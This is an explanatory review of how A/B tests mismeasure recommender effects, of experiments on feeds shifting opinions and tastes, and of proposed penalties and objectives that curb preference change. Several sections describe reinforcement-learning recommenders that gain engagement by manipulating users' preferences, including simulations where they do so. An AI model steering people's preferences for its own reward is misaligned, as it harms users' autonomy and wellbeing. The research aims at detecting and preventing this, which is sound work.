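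The user-corpus co-diverted test reduced bias most. It splits the items as well as the users, and users see only the items in their own arm, so each arm has a smaller catalogue. In *The Price of Isolation*, a paper from Snap, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of a smaller catalogue. They gave groups of viewers the same algorithm but different shares of the platform's creators. Cutting the share from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time on new and little-known posts by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

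In a real test, both arms would lose about equally, so most of this loss would cancel when they are compared. But the result would still apply to a platform with poorer recommendations than the one where the company plans to launch. According to Shen and colleagues' fitted model, each arm needs 47% of viewers and creators to keep the loss in viewing time on these posts below 5%, so only one such test can run at a time.

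Si proposes keeping all the data but weighting them. A classifier estimates e(x), the probability that an example with features x came from the treatment arm. The two models then use different weights:

treatment model: e(x) / p

control model: (1 − e(x)) / (1 − p)

With half of the users in each arm, an example with a 90% chance of coming from the treatment arm counts 1.8 times in the treatment model's training and 0.2 times in the control model's. If both versions produce the same data, every example has a weight of 1 and both models train on all the data.

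In simulated tests of two ranking weights, the bias in viewing time was 0.059 with pooled data, 0.008 with separate data and 0.005 with weighted training. The weighted estimates also varied less than a third as much as those from separate data. But weighted training still requires two models. It also produced false positives in 45% of tests of identical versions for one measure, the proportion of short videos shown.

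Weighted training also needs an adjustment if the treatment changes users' tastes. The basic version assumes that people with the same recorded features respond to an item the same way in both arms. Si notes that if they do not, the classifier must use their responses as well as the features.

There is little evidence from live systems about which method works best. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in an advertising system against a reference model trained only on its own data. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for a model trained on pooled data and 10.74 for one trained on separate data. The closest match, at 20.02, came from discarding the control arm's examples whenever the new model would have bid less for the advertising slot. But the comparison covered only one advertiser for three days, and the confidence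 intervals overlapped.

### When the test picks the wrong version

A company may not care much about an error in the size of an effect if the test still identifies the better version. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied when a test does this for two bandits that learn from the same log. They found that, on average, the test picks the better bandit if the other is worse because it explores too much, but picks the wrong one if the worse bandit explores too little.

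Their main example of too little exploration is a greedy bandit, which always shows the item with the highest average so far. In their simulations, two items get a click with probability 0.8 and 0.2. If the greedy bandit tries each once, there is a 4% chance that the better item gets no click and the worse one gets one. The better item's average is then zero, while the worse item's stays above zero, so the bandit never tries the better item again. Because this can happen, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

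In a test against a bandit that explores, the greedy bandit also trains on the results of the other's trials. These results soon correct its mistake, and it loses no clicks on trials of its own. Li and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the regret of the bandit that explores keeps growing. The greedy bandit therefore wins the test. If the company then launches it to everyone, it no longer gets the results of the other bandit's trials, which it relied on to perform well in the test.

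A bandit that explores too much gains no advantage from the shared log, because it keeps showing weak items even when the log already contains enough data about them.

Companies often expand a test in stages, and Li and colleagues recommend using this to detect the problem by watching the average result across both arms. If that average falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the winner may depend on data from the other arm. Their proofs assume that each item's click probability is fixed, so they do not cover users whose tastes change.

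Shared data can also exaggerate the difference between two versions by making one worse. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which one version uses information that the other lacks. In the simulation, training both on a combined log lowers the click rate of the version without that information for as long as the test runs.

Something similar could happen when a test compares a history-blind predictor with one that uses viewing history. The history-aware version shows the serial only to followers, who click it 80% of the time. If the history-blind version learns from those clicks, it may start showing the serial to newcomers and turn them into followers. The test would then cause a preference shift that might not have happened if either version had run alone.

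### Testing on a small share of users

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define a broader error that includes the responses of creators and other users:

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

Here ρ is the share of users who get the new version, τ_exp is the difference measured in the test, and τ* is the effect of a full launch after users, creators and training data have adjusted to it. Each version has a gap between its result in the test and its result after a full launch, and the bias is the new version's gap minus the old version's.

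When ρ is small, the old version operates in nearly its usual conditions, so its gap is small. The new version may perform far below its potential. Items it favours get too few views to become popular, and creators have little reason to adapt to it. In a multiplayer game, too few people may have the new version for them to play together. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect tests to favour the existing version in most cases.

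Zheng and Zhao give examples from Roblox, the online gaming platform where they work. Roblox launched a new thumbnail format in two phases. Tests before each phase found no significant effect, but later analyses found a positive effect both times. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and the recommender may have amplified the items that benefited. Changes to ranking objectives also showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao do not report the size of these effects or how they ruled out other changes around the launch, so the examples illustrate the bias but can't be used to measure it.

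A small test can also favour a new version. If the greedy bandit were tested on 1% of users, it would benefit from the exploration that the existing version carries out on the other 99%.

### What this could hide about preferences

None of these studies measured changes in preference, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from how interference works. A new version can change the tastes of people who never receive it, because the shared model learns from those who do, creators adjust what they make, and users influence their friends. If these effects reach both arms, they partly cancel when the company subtracts one arm from the other.

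Suppose applying a new ranking rule to someone's own feed raises that person's chance of preferring serials by 2 percentage points. Launching the rule to everyone adds another 8 points through the shared model, creators and friends. Assume this indirect effect is proportional to the share of users who get the rule and affects both arms equally.

| Share of users with the new rule | Change in treatment arm | Change in control arm | Measured difference |
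|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 points | 0.8 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 100% | 10 points | no control arm | none |

A full launch changes preferences by 10 points, but the test measures an effect of 2 points at either size. Zheng and Zhao suggest comparing the measured effect at different shares of traffic, but that would not detect the problem here. The average across both arms would be more informative because it rises from 1 point to 5 as the new system's share of traffic grows, although the company would have to separate this rise from seasonal and other changes. Running the test for longer helps when users learn slowly, but it could make this problem worse by giving the indirect effects more time to reach the control arm.

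Indirect effects rarely reach both arms equally. Luo and colleagues considered this problem in their short-video experiment, which temporarily boosted certain celebrity videos for 10% of users. The platform's model learned from all users, and videos that became popular in the treatment arm could also rank higher in the control arm. The small treatment share and the model's weighting of each user's own history probably limited this spillover. Any remaining spillover would have moved the control arm in the same direction as the treatment arm, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds.

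This kind of interference also makes A/B tests less likely to select versions that change users. Such a version gains less of an advantage if its rivals share the benefit, somewhat as with context swapping, but the users still change.

A test can also exaggerate an effect when the arms compete for something limited. Suppose a platform boosts half its creators while total viewing stays the same. Each boosted creator gains 10 views and each of the others loses 10, so the test shows a difference of 20. If the platform boosts everyone, nobody gains.

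A measured preference shift could be too large for a similar reason. If boosted gardening videos draw the best gardening creators away from the control arm's feeds, control users may lose interest in gardening while treatment users gain it. The difference between the arms would then include the control users' loss of interest, which a full launch would not cause.

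## Have recommendations been shown to change what people want?

Several randomised experiments have found that changing what a feed shows can shift people's opinions or feelings within days or weeks, usually by a small amount. Others, including some that ran for three months, found no detectable change. There is less evidence on tastes in entertainment. None of the experiments below shows that a recommender changed people because its training rewarded it for doing so.

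What a study can show depends on whether it assigned recommendations at random, measured the outcome outside the feed (for instance with a survey), and tested a recommender that optimised over a long horizon. Without random assignment, people who already differed may have ended up with different feeds. If the researchers only counted views or clicks, the feed may have changed rather than the person. If the recommender didn't optimise over a long horizon, the result can show that exposure changes people, but not that planning systems learn to exploit this.

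### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to put down their phones at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had received a reminder, so each person saw at most one boosted clip, in a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day.

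Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. The boost made a reminder more likely, but not certain, to appear. In the treatment group, 18.5% of users received one, compared with 2.3% in the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall.

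These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. If the whole difference came from people who saw one because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93% in response to one short clip. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change to the feed. The reminders may have worked as intended among people who had not used the app late at night in the week before. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this difference is only marginally significant.

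The effects outlasted the campaign. The table shows the difference between the groups in each week. These figures come from a weekly analysis, which gives slightly lower results for the campaign week than the daily analysis above.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 3 | +6.02% | +0.97% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
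| 5 | +4.41% | +0.94% |
| 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 7 | +4.15% | not significant |
| 8 | +3.60% | not significant |

The late-night differences are statistically clear in every week. The evidence on total use is weaker. In three of the six weeks after the campaign, the difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

The recommender also kept showing the treatment group a different mix of videos. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in their feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, a rise from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The share of anime rose by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4%, cars by 1.8% and current affairs by 1.3%. The share of celebrity entertainment, the category closest to the reminders, was 1.5% higher during the campaign but only 0.6% higher afterwards, a rise from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%.

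### A taste discovered, a taste changed or a later bedtime?

Luo and colleagues explain the results with the model described earlier, in which the system detects a taste users already had, in this case for celebrity videos and related content.

The persistence of the effects is weak evidence for this reading, because a new taste could last just as a discovered one could. Luo and colleagues expect persuasion or novelty to wear off once the reminders stop, but the late-night effect itself halved within a week and had fallen by about three-quarters by week eight.

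A better argument separates what the system recommended from how users responded. The categories that gained the most recommendations were those that had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content before the experiment. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, users should also have become more willing to watch those categories in particular. Instead, people watched a slightly larger proportion of the recommended videos in almost every category, and the increases were not significantly related to celebrity content.

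This is evidence against a new taste for celebrities, but it doesn't explain the general rise. The recommender may have become better at choosing videos within each category, as Luo and colleagues suggest, or people may have become more willing to watch whatever came up. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that people became more attached to the platform, but they point out that the treatment group didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

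The discovery reading also predicts that the campaign would have the largest effect on people whose tastes the system had only partly learned. The estimates fit this prediction, though none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.7% for users with a moderate amount of celebrity content in their earlier feeds and hardly changed for those with the most.

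Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because they would expect it to repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of categories changed. That argument counts against a habit of watching the same things, but not against a habit of staying up later. Someone who keeps watching until 2 a.m. one night may do so again the next, and the recommender then learns from whatever that person watches then. The timing fits this explanation, because late-night use was still higher in weeks seven and eight, although total use no longer differed detectably. A new taste for celebrities or games should also raise viewing in the afternoon. However, the boost reached only people who were on the app late at night, so any effect on them might show up mostly at those hours.

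The platform could have tested these explanations by excluding some treated users' responses to the reminders from the training data. If those users' late-night use had still stayed high, the lasting change would have been in the users, not the recommender.

The experiment used random assignment but measured outcomes only inside the app. Nobody asked users what they wanted to watch or how they felt about being awake. The recommender uses the usual weighted score of predicted responses, and the experiment did not test whether it planned ahead.

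### Judgements and opinions in controlled settings

In three laboratory experiments reported in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed participants a system's predicted rating for a television programme or a joke, and later asked for their own rating. The researchers had manipulated the predictions. Participants' ratings moved towards the predictions they had seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The size of the effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

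This is direct evidence that a recommendation can alter how people judge what they have just watched. It is weaker evidence of a lasting change in preference, because someone can give a programme an extra star without wanting to see more like it. The effect also depends on showing people a predicted rating, which feeds of short videos and posts generally don't do.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change political opinions in a more realistic setting in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants started with a liberal or conservative video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to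 five videos in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. The researchers measured their views about a week before and immediately after, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted recommendations had no significant effect in most groups. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

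The slant did change what people watched. Among liberals, it raised the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it lowered that share by 12. But someone who picked at random from the slanted lists would also have watched about 12 points more from the favoured side, so the change in the lists could account for the whole effect.

The fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. It gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates did respond to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion.

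These results make it unlikely that a short session of slanted recommendations has a large effect on most people's views of these two issues. They do not cover years of viewing or small groups of unusually susceptible people. The recommendations also did not draw on participants' viewing histories, so the experiments tested the effect of offering people slanted videos rather than the effect of a system that adapts to each viewer.

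### Turning the algorithm off

Academics and Meta ran longer experiments around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

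Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation over issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). Another experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, and it also had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A third experiment changed how much people saw from like-minded sources. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, all three experiments changed what people saw and how much they engaged but did not notably affect their political attitudes.

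These experiments randomised exposure and measured attitudes outside the feed, so they are stronger evidence about opinions than click counts are. But critics have questioned the control group that the chronological feed was compared with. In September 2024, five social scientists published a letter about the study in *Science* (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). After the election, Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds.

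For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore compared with an unusually cautious emergency version of the algorithm. This most directly affects the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content, because the ordinary algorithm might have shown them more. It also makes the attitude results less informative about the ordinary algorithm, which might have had effects that the emergency version lacked, though the letter does not show that those results were wrong.

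UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) quotes Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggesting other reasons for the null results: three months may have been too short, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people also get information elsewhere. A later experiment on X suggests another possible reason, that some of an algorithm's effects can persist after it is turned off.

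### Turning the algorithm on

In summer 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the research, and the survey company YouGov recruited the participants. Of these, 4,965 completed the surveys before and after the experiment.

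About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among these, the people who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
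- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. If views follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation.

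The accounts people follow help explain why turning the algorithm on had effects that turning it off did not reverse. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. By the end, 11.7% of the people who switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

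Following an account takes one tap, and its posts keep arriving until the user unfollows it. By prompting a user to follow an account, a recommender can therefore have a lasting effect on their feed, and perhaps their opinions, without a lasting change in their taste. The surveys nevertheless show that opinions also changed, at least over seven weeks.

The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is less certain than the effect of switching it on, because the experiment did not randomly assign people's original feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed might react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control. The effects appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to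 test this reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment during the 2020 election found a drop in self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both experiments measure the effect of the whole platform, including friends, followed accounts, groups and news, so they can't isolate the recommender's effect.

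### Moving hostile posts up or down

A feed algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted people's For You feeds on X and used a language model to find political posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. It moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

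The 1,256 participants who finished the study were Democrats and Republicans recruited in July and August 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days, then altered them for a week. It cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by 23% in the other, compared with a control group in each.

The day after the study ended, participants rated the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three or more years of the national trend in partisan animosity. However, the national average moves slowly, so a change of about two degrees can equal several years of the trend. Both intervals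 also come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned against generalising the size of the effects, because the study took place in the most heated phase of an election and the participants' feeds were already full of politics.

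*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter in which users tended to feel worse about their political opponents after reading posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological timeline. The researchers asked about each post immediately, and they note that lasting effects remain unclear.

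It is less clear whether ranking by engagement favours hostility itself. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A recommender could therefore show people more hostility just by showing them more politics. This might help explain why reordering hostile posts affected feelings towards the other party but turning X's whole algorithm on or off did not.

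### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to an RL recommender or a supervised one and then measured their preferences. Liu and colleagues themselves chose the slant of the recommendations, and Piccardi and colleagues reordered a feed that X had already produced. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues compared existing algorithms with chronological order, which changes much more than the planning horizon. YouTube's test of SlateQ compared a longer horizon with a shorter one, but it measured engagement rather than preferences. The evidence that exposure can change people therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence that a longer horizon changes what a platform recommends.

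A system trained to maximize long-term engagement would be rewarded for such changes only if they raised later engagement. The experiment on hostile posts found no significant effect on sessions, likes, reshares or time on X, so it gives no sign that colder feelings towards the other party raise engagement. But platforms care about effects far too small to detect with 1,256 people. In the experiment on X's algorithm, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to the algorithmic feed. They were still using that feed when engagement was measured, so the increase includes the feed's immediate appeal as well as any effect of changed preferences.

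The rightward shift on X is also not evidence of planning. An algorithm that only predicts the next response could favour conservative posts if they attract more responses, and the company could favour them through the weights it chooses. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of such a feed depend on its owner's preferences.

### From weeks to years

An effect too small to detect in three months could become large over several years, or it could stay small. Suppose a feed moves a person's opinion by 0.001 a week on the 0-to-1 scale from the YouTube experiments. After thirteen weeks, the opinion has moved 0.013, which is less than those experiments could reliably detect. If nothing reverses the change, it reaches 0.26 after five years.

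Suppose instead that a tenth of the accumulated change wears off each week, as friends, other media and the person's own reflection pull the opinion back. The total is then about 0.007 after thirteen weeks and never exceeds 0.01. A three-month experiment would probably detect no change in either case. So null results over weeks can't rule out a large effect over years, and nobody can estimate the long-run effect of hostile posts by multiplying two degrees by the number of weeks.

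Most participants in these experiments had also used the platforms before. If a feed has its main effect in the first year, people who have used it for ten years may show little further change, and removing it for three months may not reverse the earlier change. In that case, the researchers would find no effect even though the feed had once had a large one.

Observational studies can cover longer periods, but they have to account for people choosing what to watch. Liu and colleagues discuss a well-known study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which covered more than 330,000 YouTube videos from 349 channels and nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on milder channels outside the mainstream were more likely to comment later on channels of the far-right "alt-right" movement. Recommendations may have led them there, but people moving to the right for other reasons would show the same pattern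 of comments.

Other studies that Liu and colleagues review offer some evidence for this alternative. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked people's web browsing and found that they often reached political videos through links on other sites. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that viewers of extremist channels tended to be subscribers already, although recommendations may have introduced some of them to the channels.

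Adjusting statistically for people's earlier opinions helps, but a recommender may detect someone's growing interest in a subject from a few clicks, before the person would mention it in a survey. The feed then appears to change before the person does, even though the person's growing interest caused the feed to change.

Researchers can use bots to separate the algorithm's effect from human choice. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users and found that YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. Because bots have no opinions, this method cannot show whether recommendations change people's opinions.

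Randomly assigning users to different treatments over a long period would avoid most of these problems, and companies already do this when they keep a holdout group or vary the number of ads for many months. But apart from Facebook's six-month survey of well-being, the published results from those tests mostly concern how much people used the service, not what they came to want.

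## How could unwanted preference change be measured and prevented?

To avoid unwanted changes in its users' preferences, a platform must be able to forecast changes and decide which are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues propose a way to forecast them from ordinary logs before the platform deploys a new recommender. They offer only a cautious stopgap for deciding which changes are unwanted, and researchers still disagree about what should replace it.

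### Forecasting a shift from logs

The method uses two things that platforms already record: the slate, meaning the set of items the user saw, and the item the user chose. Preferences don't appear in the log, so Carroll and colleagues assume a formula that links them to choices:

P(choose x) ∝ (share of the slate that is like x) × e^(β × value of x)

The value of x is how well the item's features match the user's current preferences, and β sets how consistently the user picks the highest-value items. Under this formula, choosing the only documentary in a slate of comedies is stronger evidence of a taste for documentaries than choosing one from a slate of documentaries.

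A neural network takes a user's history as input and estimates how likely each possible set of preferences is. The formula turns these estimates into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit what users chose next. In training, the network also learns how preferences tend to change after different slates.

The platform can then try out a policy that it has never run:

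1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The simulation draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to step 1.

Repeating this for many users forecasts how the whole population's preferences would change. The forecast is more reliable if the logs come from many different policies, because the network has to extrapolate to histories that only the new policy would create. After launch, the platform could check the forecast with the design Google used to study ad blindness.

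The method depends heavily on the assumed formula. If people click a video because it is at the top of the screen, the network will wrongly attribute the clicks to a preference. It also couldn't distinguish a taste the serial created from one the serial uncovered. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat inaccurate formula, its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, but larger inaccuracies made them worse.

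### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts" and measure how far a policy's effects depart from them, instead of trying to define a bad shift. A large departure is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove harm.

The crudest definition of a safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other definition is a "natural" shift, ideally the way preferences would develop if the user could see and consider everything available. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers substitute one who receives random recommendations.

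They define the distance between a policy's effects and a safe shift as

D = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item under the user's actual preferences − its value under the safe preferences)

averaged over many possible histories. The distance is large if people value what they choose only because the policy has changed them. The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement:

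engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

If ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, maximising this is the same as maximising the sum of the chosen items' values under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the three values equal weight.

The two baselines can give very different distances. In the two-item example, ten showings of the serial get 7.5 expected clicks. They would get only 3.0 if the user kept a newcomer's preferences, so the distance from the initial preferences is 4.5. But random recommendations also turn nearly everyone into a follower. With the preferences that users develop under random recommendations, the ten showings would get 7.0 expected clicks, so the distance from the natural shift is only 0.5.

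The explainer gets 5.0 clicks under all three sets of preferences. With equal weights, the serial scores 17.5 and the explainer 15.0, so the penalised system still converts every newcomer. If the platform used only the initial preferences as its baseline, the penalty would prevent conversion once ν₁ exceeded 5/9.

### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. These tastes start near 130° and shift towards whichever tastes the users expect the feed to satisfy best. Users choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, and much more consistently when they are near 270°, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Under random recommendations, most users' tastes drift towards 80°.

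The researchers simulated 10,000 ten-step trajectories to train the network, holding back a quarter to check its predictions. For the main comparison, however, they trained and scored the recommenders using the simulation's true rules, so errors in the network could not affect the result. The myopic policies had a discount factor of 0 and the RL policies 0.99. The table shows average totals over 1,000 trajectories. Engagement here means the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences.

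| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL got the most engagement by driving users' preferences towards 270°, away from both their starting point and their natural drift. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The myopic policy pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, RL kept preferences much closer to both their starting point and their natural drift.

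The high combined score of penalised RL is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that score. The 30% fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative, and it left engagement below even the myopic policy's level. Carroll and colleagues call this a "slight expense", but companies launch changes for gains of a tenth of a percent, so few would choose a loss this large. Smaller penalties should reduce engagement less but would allow more preference change.

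The researchers also chose an environment in which RL would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. The simulation therefore shows that the penalty can work where this problem exists, but it doesn't measure how common or severe the problem is among real users.

A real platform would have to rely on the learned network instead of the true rules. When the researchers trained RL against the network, the penalised version had a true combined score of 15.52 and the unpenalised version 3.36. The network estimated 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised version about twice its true score, so a platform that approved any policy above a fixed score might approve a harmful one.

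### Keeping the system myopic

A simpler remedy is to reward only the immediate response. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a short horizon rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system considers, and removes the incentive for some other influence. In one of the paper's examples, a user rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Only a system that considers at least three steps has an incentive to show him these videos.

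They also prove a result for cases like the serial, where a system can irreversibly change a user's preferences and then get a higher average reward than the best it could get without the change. If the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy causes the change.

But a short horizon can also leave out harmful effects of influence, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

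The main objection is that a myopic system can still change what people want, as the simulation on the circle shows, and that A/B tests can favor a system because it does so.

### Excluding the reward from changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting a system plan ahead without crediting it for reward that it gains through the user's changed preferences. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the environment, because it is hard to specify which ones are desirable and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Training scores each action as

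reward if the system takes this action, but the user's preferences develop as they would under a default action

For a newcomer, showing the serial now scores 0.3 and showing the explainer scores 0.5, so the system shows the explainer. Later clicks don't affect the comparison, because the calculation assumes the same future preferences in both cases. If a friend then introduces the user to the serial and the user's taste changes, the system starts showing the serial, although it had no incentive to cause that change itself.

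A myopic system would make the same choices here. The two methods differ when an action has other long-run effects. For example, Farquhar and colleagues allow a news site to plan for its readers' loyalty, which it may fairly earn through good service, but not for changes in their interests.

They suggest three ways to estimate how preferences would develop by default: simulating a policy the designers trust, applying a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freezing preferences at their current values. They tried all three in a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with the outer loop scoring recommenders on the new objective. Over 2,000 steps, all three slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, whereas context swapping slowed it only at first.

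None of them stopped the drift, because in this simulation even random recommendations change users, and accurate ones change them faster by showing the same topics more often. Removing the incentive is enough only if preferences are "stable", by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They think this may be roughly true of political beliefs, but they also consider that the content someone finds most interesting might be what would radicalise them.

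The method would not stop the history-blind click predictor from converting every newcomer, because the predictor does so without any incentive. It is also hard to apply to real people. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects it must exclude, so a platform would need a simulation of its users or further assumptions about them.

### Holding preferences still

A platform could instead reward a system for leaving preferences where they are. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study this goal in a model where people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. They represent a user's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for the item, p·q, runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the new preferences point in the direction of

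p + η × (p·q) × q

where η sets how easily the person's tastes move.

To maximise liking in this model, a recommender only has to find one item that the user likes slightly and keep showing it. If the initial liking is 0.1 and η is 0.1, liking reaches 0.70 after 24 showings and exceeds 0.99 after 50. A platform that looked only at ratings would consider this a success.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore reward the system for how closely the user's current preferences match the initial ones. Their algorithm looks for a mix of items whose effects on those preferences cancel out. For someone whose taste lies halfway between jazz and folk, showing both equally often keeps the taste where it is on average, while showing only jazz would shift it. If the catalogue is varied enough for this to work, the algorithm's total shortfall in reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations.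 The system may first have to learn the initial preferences from the user's reactions, but each recommendation it makes to learn them also changes the user's preferences a little.

This reward penalizes preference change whatever its cause. If a friend gets the user interested in opera, the match with the user's initial preferences falls, and the system can raise its reward by steering the user back. A path-specific objective would give the system no incentive to do that.

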